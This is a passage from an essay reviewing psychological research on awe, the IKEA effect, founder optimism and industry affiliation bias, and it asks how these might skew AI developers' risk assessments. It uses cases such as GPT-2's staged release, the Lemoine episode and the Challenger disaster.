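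The students became slightly more tolerant of serious violations after the beautiful film, with their average rating falling from 4.95 to 4.83 on a six-point scale. After the frightening film, the average stayed at 4.94. The difference between these changes was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.078), so this is weak evidence that the two kinds of awe have different effects. The students were also judging other people's manners, so a delighted developer might not excuse a model's misbehavior in the same way.

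Threatening awe includes fear, and Lu and colleagues found that fearful people were more pessimistic about bad events. A developer whose awe at a new model includes fear might therefore estimate its risk as higher than one whose awe does not. These awe experiments didn't test this, because participants never had to estimate a danger.

### Awe and knowledge of AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, measured people's awe at AI itself while studying whether people who understand AI better are keener to use it. In the main studies, they were usually less keen. Most people in informal polls guessed the opposite, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

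In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI, then saw a report that ChatGPT had written. They rated how much they would use such a tool for four assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (hand in its work unchanged). Each additional correct answer on the test was associated with a rating about 0.05 points lower, or about half a point for ten answers.

Another study helps explain why. In it, 1,000 adults took a 17-question test and gave several opinions on seven-point scales. The questions about awe included whether thinking about AI gave them goosebumps.

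| Opinion | Change for each additional correct answer |
|---|---|
| AI inspires awe | −0.14 |
| AI seems magical | −0.13 |
| AI threatens humanity | −0.09 |
| Willing to adopt AI | −0.04 |
| AI is capable | +0.07 |

People who knew less about AI felt more awe and were slightly more willing to adopt it, even though they thought it less capable and feared it more. A follow-up to a different study found that they also thought it less ethical. Tully and colleagues conclude that these people like AI partly because it seems magical to them. For example, somebody who doesn't know that a program uses pattern matching to predict which jokes are funny may suppose that it has a sense of humor, and so marvel at it more.

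The last study by Tully and colleagues, with 1,006 people, supports this explanation. People who knew less about AI preferred it more strongly for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial. The pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need those qualities, such as checking an article's facts. But the researchers measured knowledge without trying to change it, so they could not show that learning about AI reduces awe.

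Developers know far more about AI than these participants did, but inferring that they feel little awe means extrapolating a long way, from people who can answer multiple-choice questions to people who train models. Developers also see the most surprising abilities first, and although they know how they trained a model, they often can't explain how it does a particular thing. Under Keltner and Haidt's account, they could therefore still feel plenty of awe.

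The results also suggest that awe could affect a developer's decisions without affecting their risk judgment. The people who felt the most awe tended to be more afraid of AI, yet were more willing to use it. A developer could give an accurate and alarming estimate of a model's dangers and still be too eager to release it. Comparing the estimate with a benchmark would not reveal that eagerness.

### What AI builders have reported

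Nobody appears to have measured awe among AI developers during a risk assessment, but people might cite several public episodes as examples. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and held back the full version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news or impersonate others. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Developers whose amazement led them to overestimate the risk might have acted this way, but so might calm developers who faced an unfamiliar risk and had time to wait. OpenAI described the delay partly as an experiment in responsible publishing.

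The case of Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, looks more like Valdesolo and Graham's experiments. Lemoine's job was to test whether the company's chatbot LaMDA produced hateful or discriminatory language. After long conversations with it, Lemoine came to believe it was sentient and said so publicly in June 2022. Google replied that its own review did not support the claim. No one measured what Lemoine felt, so we can't tell whether awe led to this belief or resulted from it. LaMDA had also learned from text written by people, so mistaking its output for a sign of a mind is more understandable than seeing a designer behind random numbers.

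In 2023, Microsoft researchers with early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that the model showed the beginnings of general intelligence, and acknowledged that their approach was partly subjective and informal. Peter Lee, who led research at Microsoft, told *The New York Times* that his early skepticism had turned into frustration, annoyance and perhaps even fear. His reaction resembles Keltner and Haidt's description of awe, in which a person encounters something impressive that doesn't fit what they thought they knew.

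In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was deeply afraid as well as optimistic. This sounds like threatening awe. Boris Cherny's remark about Claude Fable 5 was closer to plain excitement. Such remarks suggest that developers feel both emotions, but we can't tell from them how often, or whether the emotions changed anyone's risk estimate.

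Public expressions of awe may not reflect what the speakers felt, because amazement is good marketing. A system that sounds dangerously powerful also sounds worth paying for. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity when it held back GPT-2. The computer scientist Maarten Sap described the *Sparks* paper as an example of companies turning research papers into public relations. After Clark's remarks, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favor.

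These critics give good reason to distrust the public record as a measure of what developers feel, because companies choose who speaks for them and are likely to choose people who sound impressed. But a commercial motive doesn't make the amazement false, since someone who is sincerely astonished by a product may also be the best person to sell it. An employee who exaggerates in public may also give a sober estimate in an internal review, and that estimate affects safety decisions. Lemoine's case is the hardest of these to explain as marketing, because Google rejected the claim and dismissed Lemoine the following month.

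## Why people overvalue what they have built

People tend to value a thing more when they made it themselves, so developers may overvalue an AI system for a reason that doesn't apply to other people who like it or are amazed by it. Psychologists call this tendency the IKEA effect, after the Swedish company whose customers assemble their own furniture. Research on the effect measures how much people think a thing is worth, so it is relevant to judgments about risk only if building a thing also makes people think it is safer.

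### Boxes, paper cranes and Lego

*The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) named the effect and reported four experiments. In the first, 52 people at an American university either assembled a plain black storage box or inspected one that was already assembled. Everyone then bid on their box. The researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. Since a bid affected whether people bought the box but not what they paid, their best strategy was to bid exactly what it was worth to them. Builders bid $0.78 on average and the others bid $0.48, so building the box raised the average bid by 63%. The boxes were identical and left no room for personal choices, so the builders did not bid more because their boxes suited them better.

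In the second experiment, with 106 people, some folded a paper frog or crane and bid an average of $0.23 for it. Other people, who did not know who had made the origami or what the makers had bid, offered $0.05 for the same pieces. A third group bid $0.27 for frogs and cranes by experienced folders. The makers valued their own amateur work almost as highly as strangers valued expert work.

People seem to expect others to value what they have made as highly as they do. To test this, Norton and colleagues had 14 more students fold a crane, bid on it and guess what the average student at their university would bid. The students bid $0.19 on average and guessed $0.21, though 14 is a very small sample. This would be a problem in a safety review, because developers who think that anybody would see their model the same way have no reason to correct for their fondness for it.

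The third experiment used Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces. The researchers put 118 students in pairs, and each student bid on their own set and on their partner's.

| What the student did | Average bid on own set | Average bid on partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received a finished set | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built a set | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built a set and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the students who built a set and left it whole bid significantly more for their own set than for their partner's. Students who took theirs apart had handled the pieces for longer and could easily have rebuilt the set, but the difference between their bids was much smaller.

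In the last experiment, 39 people either finished a storage box or stopped before the final two steps. Finishers bid $1.46 and the others bid $0.59. Nobody in this experiment received a ready-made box, so we can't tell whether unfinished work adds no value or just less than finished work. An unfinished box is also a slightly worse product. The Lego result is better evidence that the effect depends on success. If it does, developers are likely to overvalue a model most just after its training succeeds, which is about when they have to judge whether it is safe to release.

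### How large and how reliable the effect is

*When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) combined 45 studies of how people value things they have made or designed. The average effect was 0.57 standard deviations. If valuations follow a bell curve, an average builder values the product more than about 72% of non-builders do. But researchers are more likely to publish strong results than weak ones, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.38 standard deviations, or about 65% of non-builders.

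The size of the effect also depended on the product. It was 0.63 for digital products that people had customized, such as T-shirt designs, but only 0.29, not statistically distinguishable from zero, for digital products that they had assembled without making any choices. The smaller figure is a cleaner estimate of the effect of building alone, although the larger one may seem more relevant to AI models, which are digital and involve many choices by their developers. People who design a T-shirt get one that suits them better, and part of the 0.63 may reflect that.

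### Effort, pride or ownership?

The oldest explanation is effort justification, in which people persuade themselves that something was worth the trouble it took. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills required some women to go through an embarrassing initiation before joining a discussion group. The discussion was dull, but the harsher the initiation, the more highly the women rated the group. If effort justification explains the IKEA effect, the engineers who worked hardest on a model should overvalue it most.

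The Lego experiment suggests that effort alone does not explain the effect, since the students who took their sets apart did the most work. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018), in *When and how does labour lead to love?*, varied the amount of work directly. They had 128 children aged five and six either build a foam monster by attaching ten pieces or finish one that needed only five. The children then showed how much they valued the monster by dividing ten coins between it and another toy. Those who had attached ten pieces did not value it more than those who had attached five. However, the difference in effort was small, and the children may have seen the task as fun rather than work.

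A second explanation is that people value what they have made because it shows that they are competent. In *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* (Mochon, Norton and Ariely, 2012), 75 people either built or inspected a Lego car. Builders bid an average of $1.20 for the car, and inspectors bid $0.57. Builders were also prouder of the car and more eager to show it off, and these feelings statistically accounted for much of the difference in bids. Building also improved people's mood, but mood did not explain the bids.

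Mochon and colleagues then tried to remove the need to feel competent. Before 119 students built or inspected a storage box, half wrote about their most important personal value, an exercise psychologists use to make people feel secure about themselves. The rest wrote about a less important value. Builders bid more than non-builders, as usual, if they had written about the less important value, but not if they had written about their most important one. The result was only just statistically significant, but it comes from an experiment that tested the explanation rather than from a correlation.

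The third explanation is psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is yours whether or not it legally is. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth, 2017) found the effect again and concluded that this feeling explained it. The evidence was correlational, since the study measured feelings of ownership without trying to change them. Pelled similarly found, across 13 studies, that the more making a product increased people's sense of ownership, the more it increased the product's value to them.

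When Marsh and colleagues told another 64 children that their monsters would have to stay on the museum wall, the children still valued them more than identical ones, so the prospect of keeping the monsters was not the cause. The experiment does not rule out psychological ownership, however, because a child can still think of a monster on the wall as "mine," as the researchers acknowledged.

Pride and psychological ownership are better-supported explanations than effort alone for why people overvalue what they have built, and the two may well work together. Neither requires long work or legal ownership, so an engineer who joined a project late but made a crucial contribution could be as attached to the model as someone who had worked on it from the start.

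Developers work in teams, and Norton and colleagues suspected that sharing the work would weaken the effect. *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect* (Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser, 2022) tested this with 128 children in Britain and India, who sat in pairs and built either a monster each or one monster together. The researchers had expected British children to value a shared monster less than one of their own, but in both countries the effect was about as strong for shared monsters as for individual ones. This finding may not extend to AI companies, where hundreds of employees may each have worked on one small part of a model.

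### Software features and student projects

Shmueli, Fink and Pliskin (2012) studied work closer to AI development. In *Over-Requirement in Software Development*, they examined why software teams add features that customers don't need. More than 200 undergraduates wrote the specification for an optional feature, and they valued the feature more afterward than before. Unlike in the experiment with foam monsters, the size of the increase depended on how difficult the task was, so effort may matter more for adults doing skilled work.

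In a later experiment, Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink found that people overvalued features they had specified or built, and also features they were only responsible for. An executive who takes charge of a finished model might therefore overvalue it without having built any of it.

The closest parallel to a formal assessment is a study at an engineering college in Jerusalem, where final-year students present their projects to a panel that includes their own adviser, and each judge gives a separate grade. Davidov and Nazzal (2026), in *IKEA Effect in the Evaluation of Academic Assignments*, compared the grades for 115 projects over four academic years. Advisers graded their own students' projects 4.6 points (about 5%) above the average of the other judges, and 1.6 points above the highest grade from any other judge. Students also rated their own projects more highly than their classmates and teachers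 did.

Davidov and Nazzal attribute this to the IKEA effect, but other explanations are possible. An adviser has followed the project for a year and may know about good work that never came up in the presentation. Advisers may also like their students, or want their own supervision to look successful. Advisers were not randomly assigned to projects, and there was no correct grade to compare theirs with.

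Overvaluing one's own work may be useful in research. Davidov and Nazzal describe computer simulations of networks where people tend to copy one another. In these networks, problem solvers who favored their own solutions did better as a group than unbiased ones. An AI company could benefit from engineers who believe stubbornly in their own ideas, but it would still have good reason not to let them decide alone whether the result is dangerous.

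### The missing step from value to danger

People who bid on a box or grade a project are not judging how dangerous it is. For the IKEA effect to make developers too relaxed about risk, valuing a system more would also have to make them judge it safer. Experiments on the affect heuristic make this plausible, since people who read about a technology's benefits then rated it slightly less risky. But those people had received new information, whereas builders can come to value a thing more without learning anything new about what it does.

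By a rough calculation, the combined effect would be small. Pelled's corrected estimate is that building something raises its value to the builder by 0.38 standard deviations. In the Australian time-pressure experiment, the correlation across students between an item's rated benefit and its rated risk averaged −0.12, or −0.37 when they were hurried. If those correlations reflect cause and effect, and if building changes judged risk only by raising value, we can multiply the two figures. Builders would then rate the risk between 0.05 and 0.14 standard deviations lower than other people. Building could also affect judged risk in other ways. Builders often know about flaws that nobody else has noticed, for example, which might make them more worried.

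Pelled also tested whether people believe a message more after helping to put it together. Some participants assembled a text about flossing or sunscreen from pieces, while others only read it. According to Davidov and Nazzal, those who assembled the text tended to agree with it less in the early experiments, and only the third experiment came out as predicted. Working on something therefore does not reliably change what people believe about it.

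The closest study to a direct test concerns financial risk. In *MyPortfolio*, Brunner, Gamm and Mill (2022) had 496 people each build one of two investment portfolios online by adjusting the mix of assets until its return and risk matched a target. Only one mix was correct, so nobody could customize their portfolio. The researchers chose at random which portfolio each person built, then asked everyone to value both. Participants also predicted each portfolio's payoff in a month and gave a range they were 90% sure would contain it. If building a portfolio made it seem safer, people should have given a narrower range for the one they built.

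In an experiment by Brunner and colleagues, participants felt more attached to the portfolio they had built, but they valued it only 0.14% more than the other one, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Their predictions and ranges for the two portfolios did not differ significantly either. The experiment was large and precise, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance, so this is good evidence that people can be attached to something they have made and still judge its risk accurately.

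The experiment's result may not apply to every judgment about AI. Participants saw a chart of possible payoffs drawn from 18 years of real returns, which left little for their feelings to influence. A developer with thorough test results on one specific danger is in a similar position, but estimating the chance of a catastrophe leaves more room for feelings. Building also did not raise the portfolio's value to its builder, so the experiment could not show how a rise in value affects judged risk.

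Freedom of choice may also matter. Brunner and colleagues cite research by Merkle and Ungeheuer showing that investors who pick their own securities are especially prone to underestimate how closely their portfolios follow the stock market, which is a large part of their risk. AI developers also choose much of what goes into their systems.

The portfolio design could be adapted to AI. Each participant, ideally a working software engineer, would follow fixed instructions to build one of two simple AI agents that answer customers' questions. Experimenters would randomly assign who built which agent and show everyone the same test results for both. Participants would then estimate what each agent was worth, how risky it was overall, and in how many of its next 1,000 conversations it would reveal a customer's private information. The experimenters would run those conversations to get the true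 figure.

If builders predicted fewer leaks from their own agent, that would be better evidence of a distorted estimate than if they rated its overall risk lower, because overall risk is vaguer. Half of the participants could see results from 20 test conversations and half from 2,000, to test whether plentiful evidence prevents this distortion. Some could also write about their most important personal value before building. If that removed both the extra worth they attach to their agent and their lower estimate of its risk, it would suggest that pride causes both.

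Such an experiment would need about 800 builders and 800 non-builders to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. If each person judged both agents and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.5, about 400 people would be enough for the basic comparison. Even 400 is probably more people than assess any one AI model, so the first test would have to use engineers from outside the AI companies.

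## Overconfidence and optimism among inventors and founders

Inventors and founders put their own savings and years of work into what they make, while people who build a box or a portfolio for an experiment have little at stake. Researchers can also compare inventors' and founders' expectations with what later happened in the market. Research on them shows why optimism (expecting too much) and overconfidence (being too sure) need to be measured separately.

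### How most inventions fared

Åstebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, examined 1,091 inventions by people working on their own, mostly in Canada. Only 7–9% reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money, while six earned returns above 1,400%. Investing in all 1,091 would have earned an average return of 11.4%, better than a safe investment but worse than high-risk securities or early-stage venture capital. Many of the inventions were everyday products, such as a milk container, a meat tenderness tester and a toilet tissue holder, and 6% were "high-tech" (Åstebro and Simons, 2003, *Innovation Exit*).

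A low success rate does not prove that the inventors were optimistic, since an inventor might know that the odds are about one in twelve and still think the possible reward worth the money. Ordinary mistakes are another possible explanation. In *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, Hogarth and Karelaia show mathematically that when judgment is imperfect, too many people will start businesses, even if all of them are less confident than they should be. This is because people who overrate their opportunity are more likely to go ahead than people who underrate it.

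### The Canadian advisory service

The inventors had all paid for a review by the Inventor's Assistance Program in Waterloo, Ontario, which assessed more than 13,000 projects between 1976 and 2000. Åstebro and Koehler (2007) describe the process in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*. An inventor paid about US$185 (in 1995) and sent in a description of the idea, along with any sketches, patent applications and test reports. An analyst, usually an engineer, compared the idea with similar ones from the program's files and scored it on 37 criteria, such as profitability and development risk. Analysts avoided personal contact with the inventor. They had no formula for combining the scores, so they used their judgment to choose an overall grade from A to E and presented it to their colleagues, who agreed on the final grade. A review usually took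 five to seven hours.

| Grade and advice | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: develop | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B: collect more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C: go ahead, but expect modest returns | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D: doubtful, further development not recommended | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

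If a grade of C or better counts as a prediction that the idea would reach the market, the analysts were right about 79% of the ideas from 1989 to 1993. Predicting failure for every idea would have been right 89% of the time, but it would have missed all 60 successes, 45 of which the analysts correctly predicted. Bad grades might have caused some failures by discouraging inventors, though Åstebro and Koehler cite an analysis that found only a small effect.

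The grades were less useful in the later period. The figures imply that 26 of the 40 successful ideas had received a D. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, to 81%, because the analysts gave most ideas a D and most ideas failed.

Forecasts can be too optimistic even when the forecaster has no attachment to the product. These analysts had invented nothing themselves, but they were still too hopeful. Of the 148 ideas they graded C or better in the earlier period, 103 never reached the market. Åstebro and Koehler think the analysts concentrated on the merits of each idea and neglected how rarely any idea succeeds. The size of the error is uncertain because the analysts gave grades, not probabilities, so the researchers had to infer how likely the analysts thought success was.

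### Inventors who kept going

*Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) examines what inventors did after the program advised them to stop. About 29% kept spending money on the invention and 51% kept spending time on it. The researchers compared 820 inventors with 300 other Canadians. They measured overconfidence by asking people to estimate how well they had done on a general-knowledge test. They measured optimism separately, as a general expectation that good things will happen.

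The inventors were more optimistic and more overconfident than the other Canadians, but only optimism predicted who would keep going after being advised to stop. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists after that advice. In *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, a thesis on clients of a Canadian evaluation agency, Adomdza likewise found an effect of optimism but not of overconfidence. He also found an effect of the illusion of control, or overrating one's own influence.

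This result is more convincing because the optimism measure covered life in general rather than the invention. An inventor with private reasons to believe in an idea might sensibly ignore the advice, but those reasons would not make the inventor more optimistic about life. However, the inventors seem to have answered the questions after deciding whether to continue, and continuing may have made them more optimistic.

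Persisting was also less foolish than it sounds. The study's clients came from the later period, when about 7% of ideas graded D or E reached the market. Inventors who gave up couldn't succeed, so the chance for those who continued must have been higher. If half of the inventors continued, the chance for that half was about 13%. That is still poor, and according to a later review of research on entrepreneurs, the extra effort produced little or no value.

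Past spending also predicted persistence. Inventors who had spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000 after being advised to stop. Adomdza found that the more time inventors had put in, the more they discounted the advice. This looks like escalation of commitment, or the sunk-cost bias, in which people continue because of money or time they can't get back. But people who have spent a lot may also be richer, have more expensive projects or be closer to finishing, and someone who is nearly finished has a good reason to continue. Neither study assigned past spending at random, so these explanations remain possible.

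Advice to stop may encourage some people to keep going. In *I'll Prove You Wrong!*, Michaelis, Spivack and colleagues (2026) found that many entrepreneurs worked harder after investors, mentors or relatives doubted them.

### Founders' estimates of their own success

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently started or acquired a business. The owners rated their business's chance of succeeding, from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10. The average answer was 8.1, and 33% chose 10. When they rated "any business like yours," the average was 5.9. About 68% gave their own business better odds than similar ones, and 5% gave it worse.

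Earlier studies had found that 50–71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years, so even 5.9 may have been too high. The comparison is imprecise because Cooper and colleagues did not define success, and selling a business at a profit is not a failure. Poorly prepared owners were also as optimistic as well-prepared ones, which is more telling. Nine characteristics that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience and starting capital, together explained only about 1% of the variation in owners' estimates of their own odds.

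A high estimate could result from general optimism or from overrating oneself relative to the competition, which psychologists call overplacement. Overplacement is often called overconfidence, but people can overrate themselves against their rivals without being too sure of their other judgments.

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested for overplacement in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round of their experiment, students decided whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of winners. The winners shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If there was room for four winners, for example, nine entrants would break even as a group, because the five losers would lose $50 in total. The entrants were ranked by chance in some rounds and by their performance on a trivia quiz in others.

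Significantly more students entered the contest when the ranks depended on the quiz. They correctly predicted that too many people would enter, so they seem to have expected the others to lose. Kappes and Sharot (2015), in *Optimism and Entrepreneurship*, explain that people who compare themselves with others often think about their own skill and forget that others may be just as good. This can also make people underrate themselves. In a similar experiment by Don Moore and Daylian Cain, too many people entered contests of simple skills and too few entered contests of difficult ones. An AI company might therefore overrate its safety work relative to a rival's if the work seems easy, and underrate it if the work seems hard.

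### Other reasons to take a bad bet

Some inventors may like a small chance of an enormous gain, as lottery players do. Åstebro's data fit this explanation as well as they fit optimism, since a few inventions earned huge returns while most earned nothing. In *Skewness Seeking*, Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto tried to separate the two explanations by testing students and executives on lotteries with known odds. Both groups took more risk when a lottery offered a small chance of a large prize. Misjudged skill could not explain this, because the outcomes did not depend on skill. In *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship*, Åstebro, Herz and colleagues (2014) interpret the results as evidence of general optimism rather than a love of risk. In this experiment, optimism meant giving good outcomes more weight than their stated odds justified, which is not quite the same as expecting them to happen.

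Inventors may also enjoy the work. In a 1931 survey of 710 inventors, the two most common motives were a love of inventing and a desire to improve things, with money third. Entrepreneurs may like being in charge, too. In an experiment described in the 2014 review, students gave up 8–15% of their expected earnings to have their payoff depend on their own answer to a question rather than a partner's. Enjoyment would help explain why more of the Canadian inventors kept spending time than kept spending money after being advised to stop. It is a weaker explanation for why optimists spent so much more money than pessimists, unless optimists also enjoy inventing more.

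People who are already optimistic may be more likely to start businesses. A British study that followed the same people for years measured their optimism before any of them became entrepreneurs. According to Kappes and Sharot, future founders were already more optimistic than other people, and they became even more optimistic after starting a business. Similarly, people who expect AI to go well may be more likely to apply for jobs at AI companies, and working there may make them more hopeful. But some people join because they are worried about AI, so selection could also work in the other direction.

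People who are more optimistic than others can also be more accurate. The 2014 review describes a Swedish study in which entrepreneurs were more optimistic about the national economy than other people and also made more accurate forecasts. The same could be true of developers who worry less about AI than the public does.

### Losing money and harming others

These studies concern the chance that an inventor or founder will fail commercially. An inventor could be far too optimistic about a toy's sales and still be realistic about whether a child could choke on it. A dangerous product can also do more harm if it sells well, because it reaches more people.

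In 2000, Mark Simon, Susan Houghton and Karl Aquino gave 191 MBA students a case study about a possible new business and asked how risky it was. Students more prone to the illusion of control saw less risk, but overconfidence made no clear difference. This resembles Adomdza's result, and the risk was again that the business would fail. No study appears to have tested whether optimistic or overconfident founders give lower estimates of the harm their products could do to other people.

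General optimism would probably lower developers' estimates of a new AI system's risk, because someone who expects good things should also expect fewer accidents. Optimism about an AI model's abilities could instead raise those estimates, as amazement could.

Overconfidence may also matter more for risk judgments than it did for the inventors' persistence. If the evidence is consistent with a chance of serious misuse anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, an overconfident developer might put it between 0.5% and 2% and see no need to prepare for the worst case. Overconfident people may also search less for evidence. In another experiment described in the 2014 review, students and managers ran a virtual ice cream stand. Those who had given overly narrow ranges in an unrelated quiz tried fewer new strategies and earned less. A similarly overconfident safety tester might try too few ways to get a model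 to do something dangerous.

Hogarth and Karelaia's argument about mistakes also applies to harm. Suppose that AI models' true danger scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assessors make random errors with the same distribution, and the company releases every model with an estimated score below 0. The released models' average estimated score would be about −1.13, but their average true score would be about −0.56. They would be more dangerous on average than the assessors thought, even though no one was optimistic, because the company would be more likely to release models whose danger the assessors had underestimated.

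### How an AI company differs from a lone inventor

The Canadian inventors had spent an average of about C$6,600 on their projects by the time of the review. An AI company spends far more on a model, but the employees who assess it did not pay for it. Sunk costs may have affected the inventors, and they could affect these employees in the same way if people care about waste in general, but less so if people care mainly about their own losses. Employees who own shares in the company, or who argued for building the model, have more reason to want it released.

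Inventors could ignore advice to stop without explaining themselves to anyone. Employees of an AI company have colleagues who can challenge them, test results they must account for and, at some companies, a published safety policy. These checks should help correct one person's optimism, but they will help less if the company has hired mostly optimists. Companies also respond differently to outside findings, and a company that succeeded after outsiders predicted its failure might be quicker to dismiss their warnings about safety.

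Inventors and AI developers differ most in what they can learn from the past. The Canadian program could eventually tell its clients that about one in ten ideas reached the market, because researchers had telephoned hundreds of inventors to find out what happened. An AI company has no such record of how often models like its own cause a catastrophe.

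## How people judge the hazards of the field they work in

A toxicologist's judgment about whether a chemical causes cancer resembles an AI safety assessment more closely than an inventor's sales forecast does. Researchers have compared toxicologists who work for companies that make or sell chemicals with those who work for universities or government agencies, to find out whether people who work in an industry see less danger in its products.

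### Toxicologists and their employers

In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic summarize a survey they published in 1992. They asked 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, the same questions about chemicals. The residents were much more worried, partly because many of them thought even a small exposure to a cancer-causing chemical was almost certain to do harm, whereas toxicologists considered the dose. But toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did, a difference Neil and colleagues called an "affiliation bias."

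The difference was particularly clear when the toxicologists considered whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals means we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues put the same question to 150 Canadian toxicologists for *Intuitive Toxicology II* and to 312 British ones for *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996). The table shows how many agreed.

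| Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

In all three countries, industry toxicologists were the most doubtful of animal tests that found cancer, although the gap was much smaller in Britain than in the United States. A general distrust of animal tests does not explain their doubt. In Britain, 52% of industry toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 37% of university toxicologists.

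People who accept a test's reassuring results and question its alarming ones would answer this way. There is also a legitimate scientific reason to treat cancer findings differently. Animals in these tests receive very high doses, which can cause tumors through damage that smaller doses would not cause, and 86% of the British toxicologists agreed that the tests overestimate human risk for this reason. Toxicologists who test products for a living may be especially aware of this problem.

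The British toxicologists also rated 29 hazards, and the gap extended well beyond chemicals. University toxicologists were much more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs and chemical pollution at work, but also in alcohol and suntanning. A chemical company has an interest in the first two and hardly any in suntanning, so at least part of the gap seems to come from industry toxicologists' more relaxed attitude to risk in general. In Canada, too, toxicologists who saw more risk in one hazard tended to see more in others, even ones as different as nuclear power and street drugs (a correlation of 0.32).

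The groups differed in other ways. Women rated nearly every hazard as riskier than men did, and they made up 38% of the university toxicologists in the British sample but only 23% of those in industry. University toxicologists also did more research and had less experience assessing risks. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the differences between employers were real but their surveys could not show what caused them.

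### Nuclear waste and nanotechnology

In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) studied how 1,011 scientists and engineers saw the risks of nuclear energy and nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did. This could mean that people see less danger in their own field, since nuclear power is mostly the work of physicists and engineers. But the difference could also arise because life scientists saw more environmental risk overall and know more about what radiation does to living things.

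Scientists' judgments of nuclear risk also varied with their employer, separately from their field. Those at universities and in state and local governments saw more risk than those who worked for federal organizations or private laboratories, or as business consultants. Federal scientists may have differed from state and local ones because the federal government runs nuclear programs, while state and local governments have to deal with waste that others want to bury nearby.

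The mix of men and women in a field can also create a gap in risk judgments. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* reports that, in a survey of scientists in Colorado and New Mexico, men saw substantially less nuclear risk than women did, and that differences in scientific training did not explain the gap. A mostly male profession could therefore look complacent about nuclear power even if the work had not changed anyone's views.

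Such differences may persist because the evidence does not settle them. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards*, describe a long dispute about whether very small doses of radiation cause cancer. Regulators usually assumed that the risk rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level. Many supporters of nuclear programs argued that this assumption overestimated the danger, while critics argued that it underestimated it. The choice of standard could change the cost of cleanup and waste disposal by more than a trillion dollars. AI developers estimating the chance of a catastrophe are in a similar position, since they have even less data and a great deal of money may depend on the answer.

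Nanotechnology, which involves engineering materials at the molecular scale, is an exception to the usual pattern. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) compared 363 leading American nanotechnology researchers with 1,015 other American adults. The researchers expected more benefits than the public did and worried less about five of seven possible harms: lost privacy, lost jobs, an arms race, use by terrorists and self-replicating robots. They worried more about the other two, pollution and new health problems.

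The researchers worried more than the public about the two harms closest to their own expertise, which concern what tiny particles do in the body and the environment. If enthusiasm had simply made everything about nanotechnology seem safer to them, they should have worried less about all seven harms. Scientists had long discussed the lack of research on those two, but few members of the public had heard about it. Scheufele explained the researchers' view in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech’s health, environment impacts worry scientists*, saying, "we don't know. The research hasn't been done." Nobody knew the true risks in 2007, so the survey could not show which group was more accurate.

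### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a better test of accuracy because it has a record of accidents. In January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of such a loss ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher estimates and the managers the very low ones. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

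NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the risk on every flight had been 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

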